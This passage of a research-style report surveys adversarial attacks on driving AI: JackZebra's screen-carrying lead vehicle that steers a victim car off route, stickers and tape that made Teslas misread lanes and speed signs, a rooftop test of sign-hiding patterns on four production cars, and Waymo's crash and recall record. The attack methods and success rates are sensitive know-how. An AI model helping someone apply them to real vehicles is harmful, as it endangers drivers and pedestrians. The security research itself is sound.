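with two constants $k_l$ and $k_\theta$, and displays the pattern for the nearest angle. In one simulated case, the victim's navigation called for a left turn and the attacker wanted it to go straight on. As the victim began to drift left at the junction, the screen switched to a pattern for a slight right turn, and the victim continued straight ahead. The lead vehicle turns the screen off at red lights and stop signs, so that the victim obeys them as usual.

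Sun and colleagues tested this in closed-loop driving in CARLA, on 39 routes with one to three junctions. The victims were SimLingo and TCP, a much smaller conventional driving network, and the attacker had the victim's weights. JackZebra brought each victim to within six metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 routes. It succeeded on 10 of the 13 routes with three junctions, and more often on the shorter routes. If every junction carried the same risk of failure, that rate would imply success on about four in ten routes with ten junctions. Sun and colleagues attributed the failures to narrow roads, traffic lights that separated the two vehicles, and crashes of the simulator software.

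The diverted cars drove much as usual. They ran no red lights, and on average they braked hard less often than unattacked cars on the same routes. But they failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, where the car had already stopped behind the lead vehicle and did not stop again at the line. On the one route where Sun and colleagues varied light and weather, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations and weakened in heavy rain and in reflected light at sunset.

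It is harder to tell how much of the result comes from the patterns. After each change of pattern, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73 percent of the time for SimLingo and 78 percent for TCP, compared with about half the time if steering were unrelated to the screen. Driving models also tend to follow the vehicle ahead, and the experiments did not include a lead vehicle with a blank screen, which would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of having a car to follow.

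Patterns built for one version of TCP also worked on two others, with the victim covering 79 to 100 percent of the attacker's route on four test routes. The versions share much of their design, so this shows that an attack could still work after a software update, but not that it would work on an unrelated car.

The physical test used toy cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The victim car was instructed to drive straight. A pattern for a left turn shifted its steering to 20 degrees left on average, and a pattern for a right turn shifted it to 13 degrees right. This is good evidence that the patterns can work through a real camera. But the phone showed the patterns in a fixed order, whatever the victim did, so nobody has tested the feedback loop outside a simulator.

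### JackZebra and the Go adversaries

JackZebra is the attack on perception that most resembles how the Go adversaries played. Both attackers prepare against a copy of a fixed victim and respond to each of its actions. KataGo lost its ring of stones over dozens of moves, none of which looked disastrous at the time, and JackZebra's victim reaches the wrong place through a series of ordinary-looking turns. A lead vehicle that matches the victim's speed also stays near it long enough to carry out a slow trap, while a passing driver does not.

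The feedback is far simpler than in Go. The Go adversary searched through KataGo's likely replies before each move, whereas JackZebra follows a fixed steering rule with five possible responses and does not look ahead. A simpler method is enough because JackZebra can falsify what the victim senses, which a Go player can't do.

The victims also differ in how well they recover. The Go adversary had to succeed only once, because the game was over when KataGo lost the ring. A diverted car keeps trying to return to its planned route, so an attacker has to maintain control at every junction, and the influence ends if the lead vehicle turns off or a traffic light separates the two.

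### From research models to cars in service

None of these experiments used a model from a car in service. DiffusionDrive, GTRS, SimLingo, TCP, TransFuser and LMDrive are research models with published designs. Most of the closed-loop tests ran in the simulator those models were trained for. The vision-language models in the sign experiment were general-purpose products answering questions about pictures.

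The commercial system most similar to SimLingo and TCP is probably Tesla's driving software, which also relies on a single network and cameras. JackZebra's strongest results require the victim's weights, and Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker could use the car's make and public information to get them or a similar model. That assumption is optimistic, since manufacturers keep such software closed. A Tesla also has a driver who is supposed to be watching, though one on an unfamiliar route might well not notice a wrong turn.

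Waymo's system is the clearest example of a vision-language model in a driverless service. The company uses the model for unusual scenes, which would include a stranger holding up a sign. Unlike the planners that DERAIL attacked, the system has a separate check on each path. In the sign experiment, the model's answer was the final decision, so its success rates can't be carried over to a car in which other components can overrule the model.

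Bouzidi and colleagues write that commercial systems already include planners like the ones they attacked, and name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos, but they do not show that either chooses paths for cars on the road. The sign attack has a stronger commercial connection to drones than to cars, since Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial drone controllers can run general models such as GPT-4o. One of them, Alvaro Cardenas, told The Decoder that he expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots, so the study is partly a warning about future systems.

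## Tests on cars sold to the public

The most direct way to test whether laboratory attacks work on cars that people own is to rent a production car, drive it past an altered road sign and check whether the sign still appears on the dashboard. This requires no knowledge of the car's software, but few researchers have done it. Wang, Xie and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies that had hidden or faked road signs in the physical world. Only two had tested a production car, and each used a single car model. Wang and Xie's team tested four models and presented the results at a security conference in 2025. Most of the earlier evidence came from security firms and laboratories that each attacked one maker's product.

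### Lane stickers and a taped speed sign

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. In another test, an image on a television screen in front of the windscreen switched on the automatic wipers. The lab also steered a Model S with a gamepad, but it did this by breaking into the car's software, not with an adversarial input.

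The lab tailored its attack to the car, which is rare in tests on production cars. *Tricking Lane Detection*, a paper from the same lab, describes a two-stage method that amounts to gray-box access. The researchers first altered images from the car's own camera and ran them through its lane-detection software, looking for markings that were hard to notice on the road but that the software detected as a clear lane. They then reproduced the best marking on a real road.

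Tesla replied that the lane result was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Tesla's argument holds only if the driver notices the drift in time. A car with about a metre to spare on each side crosses the line in about a second if it drifts sideways at a metre a second. Tesla announced a fix only for the vulnerability behind the gamepad attack. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the lab's "solid work".

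In 2020, the security company McAfee made two 2016 Teslas misread a speed limit. Its researchers began with four stickers that fooled a webcam-based sign classifier they had built. The stickers worked almost immediately on the cars, which used a camera system from Mobileye, and the display showed a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one by one, and the car still misread the sign when only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained on the digit 3. The cruise control in these cars could take its speed from the sign if the driver double-tapped a lever. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it got there.

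The four-sticker version is evidence that an attack can transfer to closed software. But a plain strip of tape worked just as well, so the camera may have been bad at telling a 3 from an 8, and the design of the stickers may have added nothing.

McAfee told Mobileye and Tesla about the weakness in the autumn of 2019, but neither planned to change the existing cars, which stayed vulnerable. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled these cases, and McAfee's attack did not seem to work on a 2020 vehicle with one, though McAfee tested it only briefly. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, and McAfee found that the newest Teslas did not appear to read speed signs at all.

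In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), researchers projected a traffic sign from a drone, and a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, notified the driver of the sign as if it were real. The camera did not control the car in that test, so the danger would have come from a driver who trusted the notification.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues studied how well published attacks work on ordinary cars in general. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them. The paper instead lists five models, the four tested and one decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. One car, called C2, could recognise both.

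Wang, Xie and colleagues chose three hiding attacks whose inventors had shown that they transferred between models in the physical world: the object-detector version of the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, an attack from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues in 2019, and one from Jia, Lu and colleagues in 2022. None of the three groups had published its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent in the original papers, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

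They built each attack twice, once against the detector YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, and printed each version for a stop sign and for a 25 mph sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit while passing the sign. They judged speed limits at that point because all three cars that read them waited until they were halfway past the sign to show the new limit. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with three runs for each combination.

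The cars recognized unaltered signs every time. The attacks had no effect in any run for 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They succeeded in all three runs in the other two, giving an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent for transfer to unfamiliar models.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked, out of 6 | Car remembers signs |
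|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |

The two successful attacks, the sticker attack built on Faster R-CNN and the 2019 attack built on YOLOv5, were both against C2's stop-sign recognition. Swapping the detectors made both fail. The 2022 attack had the best transfer rate in its own paper, 89.8 percent, and had been shown to work on an unnamed production car, but it never worked on any of the four cars tested here. The sticker attack had the worst transfer rate, 18.9 percent, yet it succeeded. How well an attack transferred between research models was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work on a car.

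The two averages differ partly because they measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the share of camera images in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted the approaches to a sign in which the car never showed it. A car that misses a sign in half its images will usually still show it.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, and one that succeeded in all three could have a true success rate well below 100 percent. Wang, Xie and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to detect the sign in every run and that no combination gave mixed results, which suggests that a few more runs would have changed little. More runs would also have been hard to do fairly. Each car's tests took over two hours, and 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten, during which the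 light would have changed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues overestimate how widely their results apply. They calculate that the results cover at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they get that figure by adding up all sales of the five candidate brands, including the decoy. Testing one Toyota Camry, if it was among the four, reveals little about the software in a Toyota pickup.

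### Signs that the car remembers

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the researchers found that most of the cars kept a sign in memory after it went out of sight. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, took it away, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving the car past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, whatever the delay. They removed a stop sign from the display, or showed a new speed limit, only as they passed the spot. C1 did not keep the sign in memory in any run.

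Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The tracking described earlier usually keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, but a car with spatial memorization stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position. The car cannot have got this information from a map, since no map shows a sign held up for one second on a car park roof.

Remembering signs is sensible for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a stop sign just before the junction and the car should still respond to it. It also makes hiding a sign much harder, since an attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach. Faking a sign becomes easier, because after one brief detection the car remembers the phantom sign until it has driven past.

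The memory does not fully explain the results. C1 had no such memory and resisted all six attacks, while both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The attacks' failure to transfer would explain most of the table equally well. Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorization "one potential major factor". Separating the two explanations requires knowing how often each car's detector missed the altered signs in single images, which nobody outside the companies can tell.

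### Every chance or only one

The effect of memory is easy to calculate if the car's chances to detect a sign are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Suppose the car gets $n$ chances during its approach, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability $p$. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, and an appearing attack at one or more:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

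With $p=0.5$ and $n=10$, the hiding attack works on 0.1 percent of approaches and the appearing attack on 99.9 percent. The attacker would need to succeed at 93 percent of the chances to hide the sign on half of all approaches, but at only 7 percent to fake one on half of them.

The number of chances depends on the car's speed $v$, the distance $d$ from which it can detect the sign, and the time $t$ it needs to register one, so that $n=d/(vt)$. Wang, Xie and colleagues also allow for the fact that an attack works better at some distances than at others. If they measure its success rate $f_i$ in each of $k$ equal stretches of road, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach becomes

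$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,n/k}$$

Against the detector it was built for, the sticker attack hid the sign in 42, 10, 24, 65, 99.9 and 100 percent of images over the six stretches from 0 to 30 metres, an average of 57 percent. At 30 mph, a car that needs one second to register a sign gets about 2.2 chances to do so over those 30 metres, and the formula gives the attack a 15 percent probability of success. If the car needs only half a second, it gets 4.5 chances, and the probability falls to about 2 percent. Hiding the sign almost perfectly at long range doesn't help the attack once the car has a clear view at 5 to 10 metres.

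The rooftop test showed that one second is enough for the three cars with memory, but not whether a shorter time would be enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They applied the formula to all three hiding attacks, against the detectors each was built for and then, as transfer attacks, against six other detectors. The figures are percentages.

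| Hiding attack | Own detector, images | Own detector, whole approach | Other detectors, images | Other detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| 2019 attack | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| 2022 attack | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Memory has the opposite effect on appearing attacks. The 2019 paper by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack looked stronger when judged by single images. Over a whole approach with memory, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6 percent of the time against its own detector and 64.2 percent against the others, far more often than the hiding attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested a refinement that made fake signs work in about a fifth more images. With memory included, it raised the success rate only from 98.2 to 100 percent.

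By the same logic, the rooftop tests were harder for the hiding attacks than an ordinary road would have been, at least in the number of chances the car had to detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes over 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, so a car that registers a sign within a second gets at least 13 chances, compared with at least two at 30 mph.

In practice, the results from successive images are not independent, because the pattern looks much the same from one image to the next. In the extreme case, a pattern might fool the car in every image taken in sunshine and in none taken under cloud. If half of all days are sunny, the pattern works in half of all images, but hiding and appearing attacks each have a 50 percent chance of success, however many images the car takes. Real attacks presumably fall somewhere between that and the 0.1 and 99.9 percent of the independent case. Splitting the road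 into stretches accounts for differences between near and far, but the formula still assumes independence, so it probably understates the success of hiding attacks and overstates that of appearing attacks.

The rooftop results point to strong dependence. Every combination either failed in all three runs or succeeded in all three, and the two that succeeded must have beaten C2 at every chance in a slow approach. That would be nearly impossible if each chance were a coin toss, but natural if a given pattern either works on a given car's software or doesn't.

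Hiding attacks are still harder, because dependence between chances can narrow the gap but not reverse it when both kinds of attack are equally likely to succeed at any single chance. Wang, Xie and colleagues rate appearing attacks as more dangerous in their analysis, but they tested only hiding attacks on the cars. One of the two earlier studies that used a production car tried an appearing attack, on a single Tesla model, so there is less evidence from real cars about appearing attacks. A phantom stop sign could make a car that responds to stop signs brake without cause, and a phantom speed limit would stay on the display after the car had passed it.

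### Lights, lanes and lidar

Most recent work on production cars tests either a part of the car or the whole car without an attacker. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles affect detection, after a series of crashes between Teslas on Autopilot and parked police cars and fire engines. They filmed a car with flashing lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, the camera of a car from a second, unnamed manufacturer, and five cheaper driver-assistance cameras. With the lights off, standard detectors recognised the car with more than 90 percent confidence. With the lights on, their confidence fluctuated and repeatedly fell below 40 percent. In one pair of images from the Tesla's camera, it fell from 98 to 3 percent. The effect was strongest in the dark, and adding a tracker did not remove it.

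An attacker could use such lights deliberately without knowing anything about the software. But Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so they ran four public ones on the footage, and they acknowledge that the crashes may have had a different cause. The experiment shows that the light disturbs what the production camera records, but only Tesla can say whether its software copes with the disturbance. Tesla replied that its programme for paying people who report flaws does not cover changes to the environment. NHTSA confirmed that some driver-assistance systems had not responded properly to emergency lights.

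*ControlLoc* (2024) describes a patch attack that shifts a tracker's estimate of an object's position. The attack succeeded 77.5 percent of the time in outdoor tests with real vehicles, but the reported targets were perception programs rather than production cars, and the researchers measured the resulting collisions and emergency stops in a simulator. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) explains that so much of this work ends in simulation because a successful test may wreck the car and injure someone. It tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with public code, in a simulator. Patches often stopped OpenPilot from detecting the vehicle ahead at close range, and the program sometimes braked very late even without an attack.

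Researchers studying lane keeping in production cars have mainly examined natural faults. Track and road studies have found that worn paint, low contrast and rain all make lane detection worse, but *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that this work doesn't establish what information the car gives the driver when detection degrades. This matters for Tesla's answer to the lane stickers, because a driver can only override a mistake after noticing it, and a lane-keeping system that follows a false line with high confidence has no basis for issuing a warning.

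Researchers have also tested production cars among other vehicles. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) describes tests on the French A31 motorway of a car that changes lanes by itself. A second car overtook it at various speeds and distances, and the researchers checked whether the first car called off its lane change. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes trials of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ on a test track in the United States, where a dummy car on a moving platform served as the other vehicle. The researchers ran these trials to show that their method works on real cars, not to judge either car. Neither study included an attacker. A dummy car that can safely be hit would let researchers test a production car against the hostile drivers from the simulator, but nobody seems to have done so.

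For lidar, the closest test to one on a production car is the mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues, which used a full-size vehicle driving itself with open Autoware software and a safety driver on board. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the phantom obstacle appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres away, and the vehicle made an emergency stop. At 45 degrees, the phantom appeared earlier, and the vehicle slowed before it stopped. A car on sale may filter its lidar data differently. University of Florida researchers also used a real vehicle, at the university's test site, when they disrupted stereo depth estimates with a projected pattern, but their announcement does not name a production model.

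### No published test on a robotaxi

No researcher appears to have published a test of an adversarial input on a driverless taxi in service. Outsiders cannot rent one to test in private, and testing one on public streets would endanger other people. The companies may run such tests, but the results are not public. Tests on cars sold to the public are a poor guide to robotaxis, because robotaxis have more sensors, more computing power and detailed maps, and no driver to catch a mistake.

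Instead, the public has the companies' descriptions of their designs. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that after McAfee's demonstration, Mobileye said autonomous cars would supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. Mobileye later gave a similar answer about printed signs that mislead vision-language models. Ismail's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such signs would matter only if one model did all the sensing and control. Mobileye says it combines several models and uses a separate component to check each proposed path. In its example, the car decides whether to brake by following the majority of its camera, radar and lidar. The system can also give less weight to a new sign that other cars have ignored. A source at a self-driving company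 told Ismail that no production car yet relies on a vision-language model alone.

These arguments are reasonable, and they should hold for a fake 85 mph sign on a street that the map lists as 35. They are weaker where the camera is the only source of information, as with temporary signs at new roadworks, which no map contains. They also don't describe the cars that people were driving in the meantime. Wang, Xie and colleagues confirmed sign recognition for 13 leading brands, and 12 of those gave no indication in their manuals or on their websites that they used anything but the camera for it.

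### Closed software

When an attack fails on a closed system, a researcher can't tell whether the system is robust or the attack was built for something else. The 28 failures on the rooftop came from patterns that were designed on two public detectors and not adjusted for the cars. In Go, too, adversaries that had almost stopped winning against a retrained KataGo recovered with further training. The 6.67 percent is best read as the success rate of an attacker who downloads published methods and tries them once.

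A more patient attacker could buy one of these cars, keep the patterns that come closest to working and improve them. The rooftop tests needed about three minutes per run, so a million runs, roughly the number of games the ring adversary played against KataGo, would take nearly six years of continuous testing. Building better substitutes for the car's detector or getting at the software directly, as Tencent's researchers did, would reduce the number of runs needed. Nobody has published an attempt to adapt a sign attack to a 2023 or 2024 production car by either method, so how long it would take is unknown.

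Wang, Xie and colleagues also measured only what the dashboard showed, and none of their cars ran a stop sign or sped up. A missing icon matters little when sign recognition only informs a driver who can see the sign, but the same error could be dangerous in a car that slows for stop signs or adjusts its cruise control to the speed limit. McAfee's demonstration is one of the few to show a misread sign making a car accelerate.

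Tests on closed software also go out of date without anyone noticing. McAfee's result applied to cameras that were already three years old, and a manufacturer can change the software in a newer car overnight. Wang, Xie and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their findings but agreed to keep the names secret. C2 owners therefore cannot know that two kinds of printed pattern could hide a stop sign from their car, or whether the maker has since fixed the problem.

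## Records from public roads

Since nobody has published a test of an adversarial input on a robotaxi, the best evidence about these cars is their record in service. Companies must report crashes and safety defects to the US government, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Outsiders can therefore work out how often Waymo's cars crash and read about some of the situations they have misjudged.

### Crash rates

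By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. It takes the human rates from police records, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It counts its own cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault.

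Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on incidents with driverless-capable cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared the remaining 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles with about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving.

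| Crashes | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Both methods show that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average driver, but the size of the gap is less certain. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the study's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

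The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, including some with very light contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

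Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit a vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 percent less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Needless braking by Waymo's cars would add to the crashes in which they are hit from behind, but so would inattentive drivers following a cautious car, and the published counts don't distinguish these causes.

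These figures apply only to Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data. Two of its former competitors closed their programmes after serious crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry.

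### Blind spots found in service

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare. It began updating all 444 affected cars on 20 December.

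The mistake came at the prediction stage, where Zhang and colleagues had caused errors by slightly altering another car's path. Both of the Waymos known to have hit the towed pickup made this mistake, though nobody had designed the pickup to fool a car.

A later fault involved school buses, which drivers in Texas and elsewhere must not pass while the red lights are flashing. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses, and the new version sometimes treated a waiting Waymo as being in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and lists 12 citations and no collisions.

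Waymo finished updating the cars in mid-November 2025, but the violations continued. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March.

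At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake after the car had correctly stopped. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

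Waymo has also had trouble with roadworks. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in a construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area. A month earlier, six had driven past closure signs on motorway ramps in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on a repair.

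In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception was not at fault, since the car had detected the water. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

These faults show that a system with a very good average record can still have blind spots, which is the first condition of the carry-over argument. People noticed them because the cars happened to encounter the situations often enough or visibly enough. An attacker would be more interested in a situation the fleet had not yet encountered.

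### Cones, blockades and pranks

In 2023 a protest group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. Fortune (2023) reported that California regulators were then considering whether to let the companies expand, and that the group argued the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass, so the car stays where it is. A cone on the bonnet is therefore a very cheap adversarial input, and it stops a car more dependably than the cones on the motorway did.

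In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver reportedly blocked Waymo's cars with a Toyota, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them, according to Cuthbertson in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*. Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to him. Cleaning cost up to $2,000 a car. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because they considered the case a civil matter.

Other people block the cars with their own bodies. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes in January 2026 while three passengers sat inside. The car would not drive off with him so close, and the company's support staff told the passengers to stay where they were. The car left once he moved far enough away. The attacker exploited the caution that kept the car from hitting anyone. Waymo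 could program its cars to push past attackers, but they might then hit pedestrians who meant no harm.

Some people simply damage the cars. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes two lawsuits in which Waymo accused one person of slashing the tyres of 19 cars in three days and another of ramming a car twice with a Tesla.

In 2025 the software engineer Riley Walz and a group of helpers ordered 50 Waymos at once to San Francisco's longest dead-end street as a prank, and nobody got in. Walz called it a "Waymo DDoS", after attacks that overwhelm a website with requests, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). The prank did not involve the driving software. Each car did what its customer had asked, but together the cars could have blocked the street.

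### No known crash from a designed pattern

Outside staged tests such as McAfee's, there seems to be no documented crash or dangerous action that anyone has traced to a pattern designed to fool a driving system. The nearest case is from 2024, when Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a stop sign on it in front of Waymo cars, and they stopped. Some viewers suggested that the cars were reacting to a person about to step into the road. Carr tried again from the pavement and a car still stopped, though at night the trick worked only some of the time, according to Carscoops. This was an appearing attack that used an ordinary picture rather than an optimised one. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the trick could disrupt traffic but records no actual harm.

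The lack of documented crashes is weak evidence that none has happened, because investigators could easily miss one. Crash reports describe the impact, damage and injuries, but not what the car's software detected just before the crash. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the federal crash narratives contained redactions, companies had blacked out some completely, and many of the rest were vague. They classified the crashes by type and by who contributed most, but did not look for signs of deliberate interference.

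The effects of an attack can also look ordinary. If a car brakes for a phantom vehicle and the driver behind runs into it, the report will describe a rear-end crash in which the robotaxi was hit. If the car stops in time or nobody is behind it, there may be no crash to report. A patch can pass for an advertisement or graffiti, and whoever put it up can take it down before anyone looks. Even correctly diagnosing the software error would not prove an attack, since fences and other regular structures can disturb depth estimates by accident.

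Waymo is better placed to notice because it has its cars' recordings. Its own monitoring picked up the first known school bus incident, which had led to no citation. A pattern that made car after car brake at the same spot would probably stand out in its data. A pattern used only once would be much harder to distinguish from an unexplained fault. The company also might not publish what it found.

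### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a particular kind of crash. If such crashes happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record is

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if a fleet has had no such crash in 100 million miles, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3 per 100 million miles.

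Even for ordinary driving, the record is too short to show that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, which puts the upper bound at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance about one time in three. Waymo has now driven more than five times as far since the service began, but says it still hasn't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

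The bound applies to future driving only if it resembles past driving. Software updates already strain that assumption, since the school bus fault appeared with one particular release and earlier miles had given no warning of it. An attacker breaks the assumption completely. Let $q$ be the number of times per mile that the fleet meets a certain trigger, and $p$ the probability that a car crashes when it does. The rate of crashes from that trigger is then

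$$\lambda=q\,p$$

A clean record limits only the product $\lambda = qp$, not $q$ or $p$ separately. If a trigger turns up by chance once in a billion miles and always causes a crash, $p$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1 per 100 million miles, one-thirtieth of the bound. An attacker who puts the trigger beside a busy road raises $q$ from once in a billion miles to once on every pass.

### Fifty failures a day

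If 1,000 robotaxis running the same software passed a pattern beside a street every day, and it made 5 percent of them fail, for example by braking hard for no reason, there would be 50 failures a day. If one failure in a thousand ended in an injury, the pattern would cause an injury crash about every 20 days. At Waymo's average rate, 1,000 cars a day on an ordinary 100-metre stretch of road would have an injury crash about every 65 years.

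Waymo runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten cities, according to Infobae, so few streets see many robotaxis yet. But an attack on one street can do far more harm there than the citywide average suggests, even if it usually fails.

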